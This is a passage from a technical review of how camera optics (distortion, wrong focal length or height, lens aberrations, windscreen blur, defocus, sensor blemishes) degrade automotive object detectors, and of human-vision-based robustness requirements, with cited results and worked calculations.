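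Studies of complete lenses use far more images but change several things at once. The lenses that Côté and colleagues simulated also blur and darken the picture, so the accuracy losses cannot be attributed to distortion. To isolate the effect of distortion, a tester would have to distort a large labelled set, move the boxes to match, leave out objects pushed beyond the frame and report results by distance from the centre. The test would also need a control, because blending neighbouring pixels softens the image slightly even where nothing moves.

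### When the wrong camera gives the wrong distance

A 3D detector estimates where an object is in metres. With a single camera, its main clue is apparent size:

distance = focal length × real height / height in pixels

A car 1.5 m high that appears 30 pixels high is 50 m away if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and 62.5 m away if it is 1,250 pixels. A detector that uses 1,000 pixels when the true focal length is 1,250 places the car 12.5 m too close, even if its 2D box is perfect.

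Much smaller errors already matter. Zhang, Kumar and Liu (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection*, gave four detectors slightly wrong focal lengths on images from KITTI. The scores are average precision for 3D boxes, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Detector | Correct value | Off by 5 px | Off by 10 px | Off by 15 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDETR | 18.6 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 11.2 |
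| MonoDGP | 19.8 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| MonoCoP | 22.5 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| MonoIA | 24.1 | 23.9 | 22.3 | 19.0 |

The scores for the correct value equal those the team reports for a focal length of 750 pixels, where 15 pixels is an error of 2%. Such a small error can lower MonoDETR's score by 40% because the 3D test for cars is strict and requires an IoU of at least 0.7. If a box for a 4 m long car is otherwise perfect, it can be off by about 70 cm along the road before it fails. A 2% error in distance reaches 70 cm when the car is 35 m away.

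MonoIA, the team's own detector, lost the least, 21%. It also performed better at focal lengths missing from its training. Both MonoIA and MonoCoP were trained at focal lengths of 900 and 1,100 pixels and scored between 22.6 and 24.4 there, but at 1,000 pixels MonoIA scored 22.7 and MonoCoP 17.7.

Moving a detector to another car usually also changes the camera positions. In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained BEVDepth, a detector that combines several cameras into a map seen from above, on nuScenes and tested it on another driving dataset, Waymo. Its mAP for cars (on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.040, compared with 0.552 for a copy trained on Waymo. When both sets of images are shrunk to the same width, Waymo's front camera has a focal length about 37% longer than that of nuScenes. A detector trained on nuScenes that estimated distance from size alone would therefore place a Waymo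 car at 29 m when it was actually at 40 m.

The two datasets also show different streets, which could explain part of the loss. To separate the causes, Kuang and colleagues rebuilt the nuScenes scenes in 3D and rendered them as Waymo's cameras would have shown them. A detector trained on the original camera layout scored 0.126 on these images, and one trained on the Waymo layout scored 0.436. Changing the cameras alone therefore lowered the score by about 70%.

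Camera height matters too. Chang, Lee and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator for *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024). They recorded the same scenes with the original cameras and with altered ones:

| Change | mAP before | mAP after | Position error before | Position error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras 0.65 m higher | 0.848 | 0.280 | 0.21 m | 1.36 m |
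| Cameras tilted by 5° | 0.811 | 0.491 | 0.23 m | 0.74 m |

The position errors cover only the objects that the detector still found. Chang and colleagues attribute the loss to the changed distance between camera and object, but raising a camera from 1.5 to 2.15 m adds only 4 cm to its distance from a point on the road 30 m away. A better explanation is that, on a flat road, the image row where a car's wheels touch the ground corresponds to a different distance when the camera's height changes. A detector that had learned to convert rows to distances at a height of 1.5 m would place a car 30 m away at 21 m when the camera was at 2.15 m.

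### Comparing the remedies

Engineers can correct the images before detection, train on many different cameras, or give the detector the camera's parameters as an extra input.

For a lens with mild distortion, correcting the image first is simple and leaves only the calibration error. It works less well for fisheye lenses, because straightening the lines stretches the picture more and more towards the edge. At 60 degrees from the axis, an equidistant fisheye image is stretched fourfold along the radius, and the outermost part has to be cut off. When Yogamani and colleagues straightened the WoodScape images in this way, mAP fell clearly below that on the raw images. A projection onto a cylinder, which keeps more of the view, did nearly 4 points better but still worse than no correction. Giving the network the position and angle of light for each pixel raised mAP by 1.4 points. They measured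 this gain only on WoodScape, so it does not show how well the method would work with a new lens.

For 3D detection, Kuang and colleagues compared all three approaches. They created varied training images by rendering rebuilt scenes from random camera positions. As camera input, they supplied maps of the focal length, the direction of view at each pixel, and the distance at which each pixel would meet a flat road. These are the scores on Waymo after training on nuScenes:

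| Method | mAP for cars |
|---|---|
| BEVDepth with its own simple camera input | 0.040 |
| Warping the images to a standard camera (two methods) | 0.116 and 0.144 |
| Varied training images, no camera input | 0.041 |
| Varied training images, BEVDepth's camera input | 0.190 |
| Camera maps, no varied training images | 0.215 |
| Camera maps and varied training images | 0.381 |
| Training on Waymo itself | 0.552 |

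Training on varied images without camera input brought no improvement. This makes sense because a car that looks large may be close or may have been photographed with a long lens, and it is often impossible to tell which from the image alone. BEVDepth's own camera input also brought no improvement without varied images, since a network trained on one set of cameras has little opportunity to learn what the camera values mean.

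The best result came from training on random cameras with heights from 1.5 to 2.2 m and focal lengths from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original. Waymo's front camera falls just inside both ranges, with a height of 2.1 m and a focal length about 1.37 times the original. The test therefore shows only that the method can handle a new camera within the range it trained on, and a requirement should not extend beyond that range without further tests.

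Zhang and colleagues also found that a network trained on varied focal lengths needs the right camera input. Training MonoCoP on several simulated focal lengths lowered its score on KITTI from 23.6 to 21.7. MonoIA, which builds on MonoCoP, scored 22.2 when it received the focal length as a plain number. It scored 24.4 when it instead received an encoding of a language model's description of how that focal length changes a picture. These scores are for KITTI's ordinary images, so they don't measure how much varied training helps on unfamiliar cameras.

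A small number of labelled images from the new cameras can also help. Chang and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes to give consistent distances where the views of neighbouring cameras overlap, which brought its mAP on Waymo to 0.349. Further training with 5% of Waymo's labels raised it to 0.424.

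## Blur from lenses, windscreens and ageing cameras

Lenses and windscreens also blur the image, and heat and age can change the amount of blur. Blur, like fog, does not move the expected boxes. How much a given blur harms detection depends largely on how many pixels an object covers.

### How a lens error becomes blur

Light from a distant point reaches the camera as an almost flat wave. A perfect lens would bend it into a spherical wave that converges on one spot of the sensor. In a real lens, parts of the wave run slightly ahead of this ideal shape or lag behind it. The wavefront error W is the size of that lead or lag at each point of the aperture, the opening that lets light through the lens. The point spread function (PSF) follows from it:

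PSF = |F{ P · exp(2πi · W/λ) }|²

P is 1 inside the aperture and 0 outside it, and λ is the wavelength of the light. F is the Fourier transform, which here adds up the waves that reach each spot on the sensor from all parts of the aperture. Errors in W put these waves out of step, so light moves from the centre of the PSF to its surroundings. The PSF also depends on the aperture's size and shape, and *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) simulates how these affect the recognition of traffic signs, traffic lights and the digits on speed signs.

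A program blurs a test image by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a copy of the point spread function (PSF), scaled to that pixel's brightness, and adds up the copies. A single PSF only approximates the blur across a whole image, because the blur of a real lens changes from the centre to the edge.

The modulation transfer function (MTF) describes the same blur as a loss of contrast. It is the magnitude of the PSF's Fourier transform, scaled so that the broadest patterns have a value of 1. Engineers often give the fineness of a pattern in cycles per pixel. The finest pattern a sensor can record has one light and one dark pixel per cycle, or 0.5 cycles per pixel, which is called the Nyquist frequency. A common summary figure is MTF50, the frequency at which half the contrast remains. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller,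 Braun and Keuper, 2025) gives the example of a good lens with an MTF50 of about 0.25 cycles per pixel and a poor one with 0.0625.

If the PSF is Gaussian, the fraction of contrast that remains at frequency f is 2^(−(f/MTF50)²). The pedestrian at 40 m in the SMIRK example is about 14 pixels wide, so the legs and the gap between them form a pattern that repeats roughly every 10 pixels.

| Distance of pedestrian | Pattern repeats every | Contrast kept by the good lens | Contrast kept by the poor lens |
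|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 px | 90% | 17% |
| 20 m | 20 px | 97% | 64% |
| 10 m | 40 px | 99% | 90% |

In fog with a visibility of 60 m, the pedestrian at 40 m retains a similar share of contrast, 14%. But fog fades the whole figure into the background, while blur mostly removes the detail within it.

### The common aberrations

Engineers write W as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials, each with its own coefficient. Most of the important polynomials correspond to a familiar lens error, or aberration. Colour errors arise because the coefficients differ between wavelengths.

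| Aberration | What the light does | Image of a single point |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | Rays meet in front of the sensor or behind it | A round disc |
| Spherical aberration | Rays through the rim of the lens meet at a different depth from rays through its middle | A bright core with a halo |
| Astigmatism | Rays in two perpendicular planes meet at different depths | An ellipse or a short line |
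| Coma | Slanting rays through different zones of the lens meet at different places | A comet with a tail |
| Chromatic aberration | Red, green and blue light meet at different depths or places | A spot with coloured fringes |

Manufacturing errors too small to see can add to a lens's aberrations. Müller and colleagues modelled a five-element lens similar to those in cars and moved the second element 10 µm off-centre. This increased the astigmatism and coma towards the edge of the image.

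### What simulated lenses cost a detector

Müller and colleagues built two sets of blurred images. The first, OpticsBench, isolates individual aberrations using four types of blur (astigmatism, coma, a three-pointed blur called trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration), each at five levels of severity. They matched the size of each PSF to ImageNet-C's defocus filter, which spreads every point into a plain disc, so differences between the results should come from the shape and colour of the blur, not its amount. They applied OpticsBench to COCO and to NuImages, a set of street scenes.

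The second set, LensCorruptions, uses real lens designs. The team took 718 designs of photographic lenses from a public database, traced light through each of them and ranked them by their average MTF50. They then picked 100 at even steps of quality. With the blur at five distances from the centre of each lens, this gave 500 versions of 1,000 COCO images. The table gives mAP@50:95 for six of the eight detectors they tested, and the average for all eight:

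| Detector | Sharp images | LensCorruptions | OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 29.1 | 16.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.4 | 18.4 |
| RetinaNet | 41.0 | 34.4 | 23.9 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.6 | 36.8 | 21.9 |
| YOLOX | 50.6 | 43.8 | 30.6 |
| DINO | 58.9 | 50.4 | 38.0 |
| Average of all eight | 47.0 | 38.6 | 25.7 |

Deformable DETR scores 5.6 points higher than RetinaNet on sharp images but 2 points lower on OpticsBench, so the detector that does better on sharp images may do worse with a poor lens.

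Neither average predicts how much accuracy a detector would lose in a car. OpticsBench is a stress test, and Müller and colleagues expect real blur across a whole image to be smaller. LensCorruptions weights bad and good lenses equally, although buyers would favour good ones, and it leaves out manufacturing errors. The spread across lenses is more informative. The average mAP of the eight detectors ranged from about 20 with the worst lenses to about 45 with the best, and its correlation with the lens's MTF50 was above 0.8.

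Position in the image also matters, with average mAP falling from 40.9 with the blur from the centre of the lens to 35.7 with the blur from near the edge. Someone stepping into the road from the side first appears near the edge, where the lens also distorts shapes most. Müller and colleagues treat geometric distortion as a separate question and leave it out, so their figures do not measure the combined effect of blur and distortion.

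Blur affected labels more than box positions. The team estimated how many points of mAP@50 each detector would gain from correcting all its errors of one type. The average gain from correcting wrong labels rose from 2.7 points on sharp images to 5.3 on OpticsBench, while the gain from correcting badly placed boxes fell from 6.4 to 5.6. This fall does not show that blur improves box placement, because objects that a detector misses entirely do not count as badly placed boxes.

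Blur can also shift objects relative to their boxes. A coma PSF has a one-sided tail, and its centre was up to 1.7 pixels from the centre of its grid, so the convolution moved every object slightly. At the highest severity, this shift lowered mAP for all the detectors compared. The team therefore centred each PSF on its centre of mass, and any tester who compares boxes by IoU should do the same.

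### Why a disc is a poor substitute for a lens

Many robustness tests include only disc-shaped or bell-shaped blur. To find out whether this is enough, Müller and colleagues ranked image classifiers by accuracy under ImageNet-C's disc blur and again under each OpticsBench blur of the same size. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The values below exclude models with special robustness training. The last column converts τ into the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

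| Blur compared with the disc | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus and spherical aberration | 0.36 | 68% |
| Astigmatism | 0.34 | 67% |
| Trefoil | 0.29 | 65% |
| Coma | 0.06 | 53% |

Classifier rankings under the disc blur barely predict which classifier copes best with coma, but the OpticsBench blurs also predict each other's rankings only weakly to moderately. Some of the disagreement may come from models with nearly equal accuracy, whose ranks can easily swap.

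These rankings cover classifiers. There is less evidence for detectors, but it supports the same conclusion. At medium severity, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN made the fewest labelling errors under disc blur and the most under astigmatism and coma, so a test with disc blur alone would have made both look better than they are. The shape of the blur made little difference to labelling errors for DINO and YOLOX.

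The benefit of training on blurred images also depends on the blur's shape. Müller and colleagues used the OpticsBench PSFs to mix randomly blurred copies into the training images, which improved Faster R-CNN's mAP on OpticsBench by 7.7% on average. Classifiers trained this way gained least on disc blur, which the training had not included.

### Focus that varies between cameras and over time

Cameras of the same model rarely have exactly the same focus, but training images usually come from a few cameras with one focus setting each. In *SOLAS 1.1*, Jakab, Herrera Vazquez and colleagues (2026) simulated this mismatch for two lenses, with fields of view of 100 and 150 degrees. They modified test images from four driving datasets to match nine focus settings, chosen to represent the range of production tolerances. KITTI and WoodScape contain real images, and Virtual KITTI 2 and Parallel Domain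 WoodScape contain computer-generated ones.

Align DETR was the most accurate detector in good focus and stayed robust on all four datasets as long as the sensor was within 20 µm of its nominal position. At 100 µm in either direction, YOLOv11x outperformed it by 1.5% to 12.2% in mAP@50:95, depending on the dataset. A manufacturer that can hold every camera within 20 µm therefore has reason to prefer Align DETR. If its cameras vary more than that, it should compare the two detectors across the range of defocus its cameras actually have. Another option is to train Align DETR on defocused images, which recovered the lost accuracy.

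A defocus limit in micrometres applies only to a particular camera. Without other aberrations, defocus of Δz spreads a point into a disc |Δz|/N wide, where N is the f-number (the focal length divided by the aperture width). In a camera with an f/2 lens and pixels 3 µm wide, 20 µm of defocus gives a disc about 3 pixels across. At 100 µm, the disc is almost 17 pixels across, wider than the SMIRK pedestrian at 40 m. At f/4, both discs would be half as wide.

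Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, tested defocus in a real camera. They rebuilt a modern car camera so that its sensor could move relative to the lens, and photographed a fixed scene with people, bicycles and cars from distances of 2 to 100 m. At each distance they used nine focus positions from +30 to −50 µm. They took the ground truth from the frames in nominal focus.

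| Distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 m | Large and small detectors did well despite the defocus |
| 60 m | Acceptable at low defocus |
| Beyond 60 m | Recall below 0.5 |
| 100 m | One object found, or none |

Precision stayed close to 1 for several detectors, meaning they rarely reported something that was not there, but they stopped reporting distant people and vehicles. They would have met a tolerance based only on false alarms at any focus setting. The experiment used a single static scene, so the distances may not apply to other roads or cameras.

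In *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024) looked for the minimum sharpness that six detectors need at each distance, using unprocessed sensor images of pedestrians and cars up to 100 m away. They also found that blur disproportionately harms the detection of small objects. A focus requirement should therefore include a distance or an object size in pixels, just as a fog requirement needs both a visibility and a distance.

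In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues heated ten lenses from room temperature to 85 °C. Contrast changed by about 10% at 60 line pairs per millimetre, a pattern that repeats about every 5.6 pixels on a sensor with 3 µm pixels. Their simulations also showed astigmatism and coma, probably because heat tilts some of the lens elements, so a test with defocus alone does not fully represent a hot camera.

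In *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2026) put six series-production cameras through 2,000 heating and cooling cycles, equivalent to 80% of their service life. Sharpness rose during the first 250 cycles, levelled off and then declined slowly. The best focus moved from red light towards blue, which suggests that the sensor had shifted forwards. At the end, all six cameras kept more than half the contrast at 60 line pairs per millimetre.

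That last figure allows a rough comparison with the simulations. In an f/2 lens without other aberrations, contrast at this frequency falls to half when the defocus reaches about 24 µm. If the six cameras had such lenses, their defocus after ageing was not far beyond the 20 µm that Align DETR tolerated. Six cameras are too few to show how the worst one in a million would age.

### Limits for cameras and windscreens

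Factories test each camera at the end of the production line and scrap those outside the optical limits. Limits that are too strict waste finished cameras, while limits that are too loose put cameras on the road with detectors that miss people. Braun (2022) uses these limits in *Automotive mass production of camera systems* as a detailed example of how hard it is to guarantee the safety of AI functions across millions of vehicles.

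Windscreens add a further difficulty, because their makers test the glass before anyone fits it to a car. The established measure is refractive power, the strength of the glass as a lens, in dioptres. Mathematically, it is the curvature of the wavefront error along one direction:

D = ∂²W/∂x²

Wolf and colleagues show that the industry's refractive power specification can miss oblique astigmatism because it covers only the horizontal and vertical directions. This aberration has a wavefront error of the form W = a·x·y, whose second derivatives with respect to x and y are both zero, however large a is. Along the two diagonals, the same glass has refractive powers of +a and −a. A windscreen can therefore pass the test with zero measured refractive power and still smear the image diagonally.

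MTF seems a natural replacement because, for independent optical parts, engineers can multiply the MTFs to get the whole system's MTF. This would allow separate limits for glass and camera. Wolf and colleagues tested whether this works by photographing a target with a driver-assistance camera, first without a windscreen and then through one. The windscreen lowered the contrast in one direction from 52% to 39%. In the other direction, it raised the contrast on two edges from 45% and 47% to 52% and 54%. Multiplication cannot explain the increase, because the glass would need an MTF above 1.

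The increase comes from focus. The windscreen shifts the camera's focus, and the lens has a focus error that varies across the image. The two shifts add up, so if they have opposite signs, the windscreen can correct the lens's error. Separate MTF limits for the windscreen and the lens can therefore reject a good combination or accept a bad one. Measuring the two together would avoid this, but it would have to be done in the assembled car because fitting the windscreen changes its shape and internal tension.

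MTF values are also hard to compare between factories. A supplier and a car maker can get different values for the same part because the measurements depend on lighting, target distance and camera settings, and no chain of calibration links them to a national standards institute.

In the Karlsruhe doctoral thesis *Safeguarding AI-based autonomous driving against distribution shifts induced by wavefront aberrations*, Wolf (2025) writes that windscreen blur used to be narrower than a pixel but became a problem with telephoto cameras, which look far ahead on motorways. Blur increases with focal length because a windscreen with refractive power D shifts the focus by about f²·D, where f is the focal length. For 0.05 dioptres, the shift is 1.7 µm at a focal length of 5.8 mm and 31 µm at 25 mm. At f/2 with 3 µm pixels, the blur disc is about a quarter of a pixel wide in the first camera and 5 pixels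 wide in the second.

Wolf proposes to correct distortion in software and to limit blur through stricter glass requirements, because removing blur in real time would take too much computing power. Stricter requirements involve trade-offs, since makers already have to balance optical quality against other properties, such as how the windscreen breaks when a head hits it. To justify these trade-offs, a manufacturer needs an optical measure that predicts how well the network will perform.

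*Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* compares four candidates. Its authors simulated windscreens with random amounts of defocus and astigmatism and ran two networks on the blurred images. One performs semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. The other combines segmentation with the detection of vehicles, traffic lights and traffic signs. Neither refractive power nor the MTF at half the Nyquist frequency predicted the networks' performance reliably. Two measures that use the whole MTF curve did better:

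Strehl ratio = ∫ MTF df / ∫ MTF_ideal df

Optical informative gain = ∫ MTF² df / ∫ MTF_ideal² df

MTF_ideal is the curve of the same camera without aberrations. One likely reason for the difference is that contrast at a single frequency describes strong blur poorly. For example, two bell-shaped blurs with an MTF50 of 0.0625 and 0.1 cycles per pixel keep about 0% and 1% of the contrast at half the Nyquist frequency (0.25), so a test at that frequency barely separates them. For details that repeat every 10 pixels, they keep 17% and 50%. The area under the second curve is 60% larger than under the first.

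This can be consistent with the close link between MTF50 and mAP in LensCorruptions, which averages MTF50 over the image and covers lenses from excellent to very poor. A factory limit requires ranking windscreens of similar quality, and a measure can fail at that even if it separates excellent lenses from very poor ones.

The better measures are not ready for use as detection limits either. The results come from batches of 20 and 40 images and mostly concern segmentation, and the second network's score combines all its tasks. Wolf expects segmentation to be more sensitive to blur than object detection. If that is right, limits based on segmentation would be stricter than a detector needs, but the recall figures for distant objects are a reason to test this first. A Strehl ratio for the glass alone cannot show whether the glass's defocus will cancel the lens's or add to it. Wavefront errors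 add with their signs, so a maker could measure W on the glass and combine it with the camera's W in a simulation. Wolf and colleagues consider the standard wavefront sensor too slow and expensive for checking every windscreen, and suggest using it in the laboratory to find which simpler measurement would be enough.

### Blemishes on the sensor

Particles that settle in a camera during assembly can leave spots in every image it takes. In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2023) study how these blemishes affect detectors and argue that a factory's quality control should take into account what the images will be used for.

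A production limit for blemishes is easier to derive from detection results than one for windscreens, because a tester can paste a spot of known size and darkness into labelled images. The tester can then enlarge the spot and move it across the image to find the largest size at which the detector still meets its output tolerance. The limit should depend on position, because a spot 14 pixels wide can cover the full width of the SMIRK pedestrian at 40 m if it lies where distant pedestrians appear, but would do little harm in the sky. Averaging over random positions would hide this difference, which matters because a blemish stays in the same place for the life of the camera.

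### Focus errors that sharpen the image

Molloy and colleagues found a much more complex relationship between focus and detection than a limit such as ±20 µm seems to imply, which is that detection is best at the nominal focus and gets steadily worse on either side. They attribute this complexity to field curvature, chromatic aberration and astigmatism. With field curvature, the sharpest image lies on a curved surface while the sensor is flat, so moving the sensor slightly can blur the centre of the image and sharpen the edge. Moving it can also bring blue light into focus at the expense of red, or vertical edges at the expense of horizontal ones. A slight defocus can therefore raise accuracy for some objects while lowering it for others. The windscreen that sharpened one direction and the cameras that became sharper early in their ageing test show that such gains in sharpness occur in real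 hardware.

Testing only the two ends of a focus range is therefore not enough, for the same reason that a binary search can miss a failure in light fog. A tester should cover both directions in small steps and report results by image region. The limits may be unequal, for example +15 and −30 µm. Because some focus shifts improve detection, the criterion should count only changes that make it worse.

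The limit must also apply to the sum of all focus shifts. Suppose a detector tolerates 20 µm in either direction, and the car maker allows the camera and the windscreen 20 µm each. A camera at +20 µm behind glass at −20 µm is in perfect focus, but behind glass at +20 µm it is 40 µm out of focus, even though both parts passed their tests. To keep the total within the detector's limit, the two allowances must add up to less than 20 µm, because heat and ageing also shift the focus.

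## Setting the permitted change by what people can still see

A detector does work that a driver's eyes would otherwise do, so engineers could use human eyesight to set the range of image changes it must tolerate. Hu and colleagues proposed in 2022 that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's. Under this rule, a detector must withstand any fog in which people still recognise a car, but it need not withstand thicker fog. The limit comes from an experiment with people, so it does not depend on the detector under test.

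### Noise that a formula judged invisible

In their 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues began with changes that people cannot see. If nobody can tell two images apart, a detector should treat them the same. They identified invisible changes with the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), which Chandler and Hemami (2007) introduced in *VSNR*. The formula first estimates how much contrast a distortion needs before people notice it in a particular image, since busy texture hides noise better than a clear sky does. If the distortion is below that threshold, VSNR is infinite. Otherwise, a second stage computes a finite score from the visible distortion. The result depends on screen brightness and viewing angle, so noise that is invisible from across a room may be visible up close.

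In the YOLOv4 test described earlier, Hu and colleagues searched for the strongest noise that was still invisible in the street photograph according to VSNR. The limit was a variance of 0.067, but a variance of 0.001 was enough to change the detections.

The noise was probably visible. The paper does not give the brightness scale, but these variances make sense only on a scale from 0 to 1, because on a scale from 0 to 255, rounding the pixels to whole numbers would have removed the noise. A variance of 0.001 is then a standard deviation of 0.032, or about 8 of 256 brightness steps, which many people would notice as faint grain in a smooth area. A variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of about a quarter of the whole range, which anyone would see. The example shows that slight noise can change YOLOv4's output, but it relied on the formula alone to judge whether people could see the noise,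 which has to be checked with viewers.

### Visual change, from 0 to 1

Most weather is visible long before it hides anything, so the 2022 paper also covers visible changes. A transformation's own settings are a poor scale for these, because the same setting can help one image and harm another. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, while brightening a pale one washes them out. Hu and colleagues therefore defined the visual change Δv between an original image x and its altered version x′:

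Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF > 1

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure from Sheikh and Bovik's *Image Information and Visual Quality*, estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the altered image, as a share of what the same viewer could extract from the original. If a viewer could extract 5.0 bits per pixel from the original and 2.0 from the altered image, VIF is 0.4 and Δv is 0.6. For a plainer original with only 2.1 bits per pixel, the same 2.0 bits give a VIF of 0.95 and a Δv of 0.05.

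To compute these amounts, the program splits both images into layers of finer and coarser detail and compares them patch by patch. It treats every alteration as a loss of contrast plus added noise. In simplified form,

VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²S / (σ² + n²)) / Σ log₂(1 + S / n²)

S is the strength of the detail in a patch of the original, g is the share of its contrast that remains, and σ² is the variance of the added noise. The constant n² represents noise in the viewer's visual system. An unaltered image has g = 1 and σ² = 0, so VIF is 1. Raising the contrast without adding noise makes both g and VIF larger than 1, and Δv treats this improvement as no change.

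The formula also shows why the same Δv limit corresponds to different fog visibilities for different patches. At 50 m, fog with a visibility of 100 m leaves 22% of the contrast, so g = 0.22. Δv is then 0.44 for a strongly textured patch with S/n² = 1,000 and 0.84 for a smooth patch with S/n² = 10.

Sheikh and Bovik tested VIF on 779 altered images, each rated by 20 to 25 people. It correlated with the ratings at 0.95, compared with 0.83 for a common measure based on pixel error. But the raters judged how visible and annoying the flaws were, and a car can still be obvious in a picture that looks terrible. The link between VIF and the ratings also varied more by type of damage when quality was poor, and most of the limits that Hu and colleagues found are in that range.

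### Two requirements

Hu and colleagues write their rule as two requirements. Correctness-preservation compares a model's answers with the ground truth:

m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

Here m is a performance score, such as accuracy for a classifier or average precision for a detector, and t_c is the largest visual change that leaves people's accuracy unaffected.

Prediction-preservation compares the model's answers with its own earlier ones and needs no labels:

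s(altered images with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(altered images with Δv ≤ v₀)

The similarity s is 1 minus the average distance between the outputs for the original and the altered image. For a classifier, the distance is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes, so s is the share of labels that stay the same. The limit t_p is the largest visual change that doesn't affect people's answers. A model compared with itself on identical images would always score 1, which is too strict a target, so the right-hand side uses the least altered images instead. Their limit v₀ is a low percentile of Δv, the fifth in the human experiment.

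In the paper's example, the classifier ResNet50 labels three photographs and six brightened versions of them. It labels one of the three originals and two of the six brightened images correctly. Its accuracy is one third on both sets, so it meets correctness-preservation. It keeps its original label on all three slightly brightened images but on only five of the six brightened images overall, so it fails prediction-preservation. A model that is wrong two times in three can therefore meet correctness-preservation, so a safety case also needs a minimum accuracy on the original images.

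Hu and colleagues also point out in a poster on the work that each requirement rules out a failure that the other allows. A model that satisfies only correctness-preservation may recognise the same number of objects before and after the change, but different ones. A model that satisfies only prediction-preservation may keep its wrong answers and change some right ones.

### The experiment with 2,000 people

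To find t_c and t_p, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that cut short further processing of it. They then chose between "car" and "not car".

The team selected transformations using a checklist of hazards for computer vision. Of 50 transformations in two public software collections, 45 matched a listed hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. The team kept one per hazard, which left eight: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. These do not include fog, rain or falling snow.

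For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and five judged each original. That gave 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so a "preserved" human answer means that one person's answer on the altered image matched another person's on the original. This makes people look less consistent than they are.

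The team then sorted the image pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals of equal width and smoothed the results. They used a one-sided binomial test to compare people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals. The limit t_c is meant to be the Δv at which accuracy drops significantly, and the same test on preserved answers gives t_p. The printed rule requires a probability of at least 0.05, although a significant drop normally means a p-value below 0.05. The team repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

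| Transformation | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

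For frost on ImageNet, a model's accuracy must not fall as long as Δv is at most 0.84, and its predicted labels must not change as long as Δv is at most 0.91. In the poster's examples, the frost is barely noticeable at 0.005, people can still recognise the object at 0.71, and they can no longer recognise it at 0.96.

The limits on Δv range from 0.48 to 0.98 across transformations, but they would be about the same if Δv measured how hard an object is to recognise. Blur, for example, removes fine detail, which counts heavily in VIF, but people can still recognise a car by its outline. Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring a separate limit for each transformation, so the limit for frost can't be applied to fog.

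One weakness of the statistical rule is that a larger experiment gives a stricter limit. Suppose people are right on 90% of the originals, and an interval contains 125 answers. Their accuracy has to fall below about 86% before the test detects a drop. With 12,500 answers, the test would detect a drop to 89.6%, which occurs at a smaller Δv, even though people perform the same in both experiments. Setting a permitted drop, such as two percentage points, and measuring the Δv at which people reach it would avoid this.

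Hu and colleagues checked whether the limits would hold for other pictures by repeating the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. The curves matched those for the full data, but this is weak support because the full data contain both subsets. The limits do not hold for a different kind of picture. The frost limit for t_c falls from 0.84 on ImageNet to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, and the contrast limit for t_p rises from 0.28 to 0.86. A car maker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras and roads.

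### Checking ResNet50 and twelve other models

To check a model, Hu and colleagues draw random batches of images, alter each image within the human limit and compare the results with those for the originals. The difference is the reliability distance, which is positive if the model falls short. The model passes only if they can be 95% confident that the distance is zero or less:

mean distance + 1.645 · σ ≤ 0

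For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, they used 200 batches of 50 images. Accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy images.

| Requirement | Mean distance | σ | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preservation | 0.0045 | 0.0061 | 0.0145 | Fail |
| Prediction-preservation | 0.0011 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | Fail |

This test is very hard to pass. With σ at 0.0061, a model that lost no accuracy would have an upper bound of 0.0100 and fail. To pass, ResNet50 would have needed 100.53% accuracy on the noisy images. Larger batches would reduce σ, but even if σ were ten times smaller, ResNet50 would still fail both requirements, with upper bounds of 0.0055 and 0.0018. A workable version would add an output tolerance that allows a small loss of accuracy.

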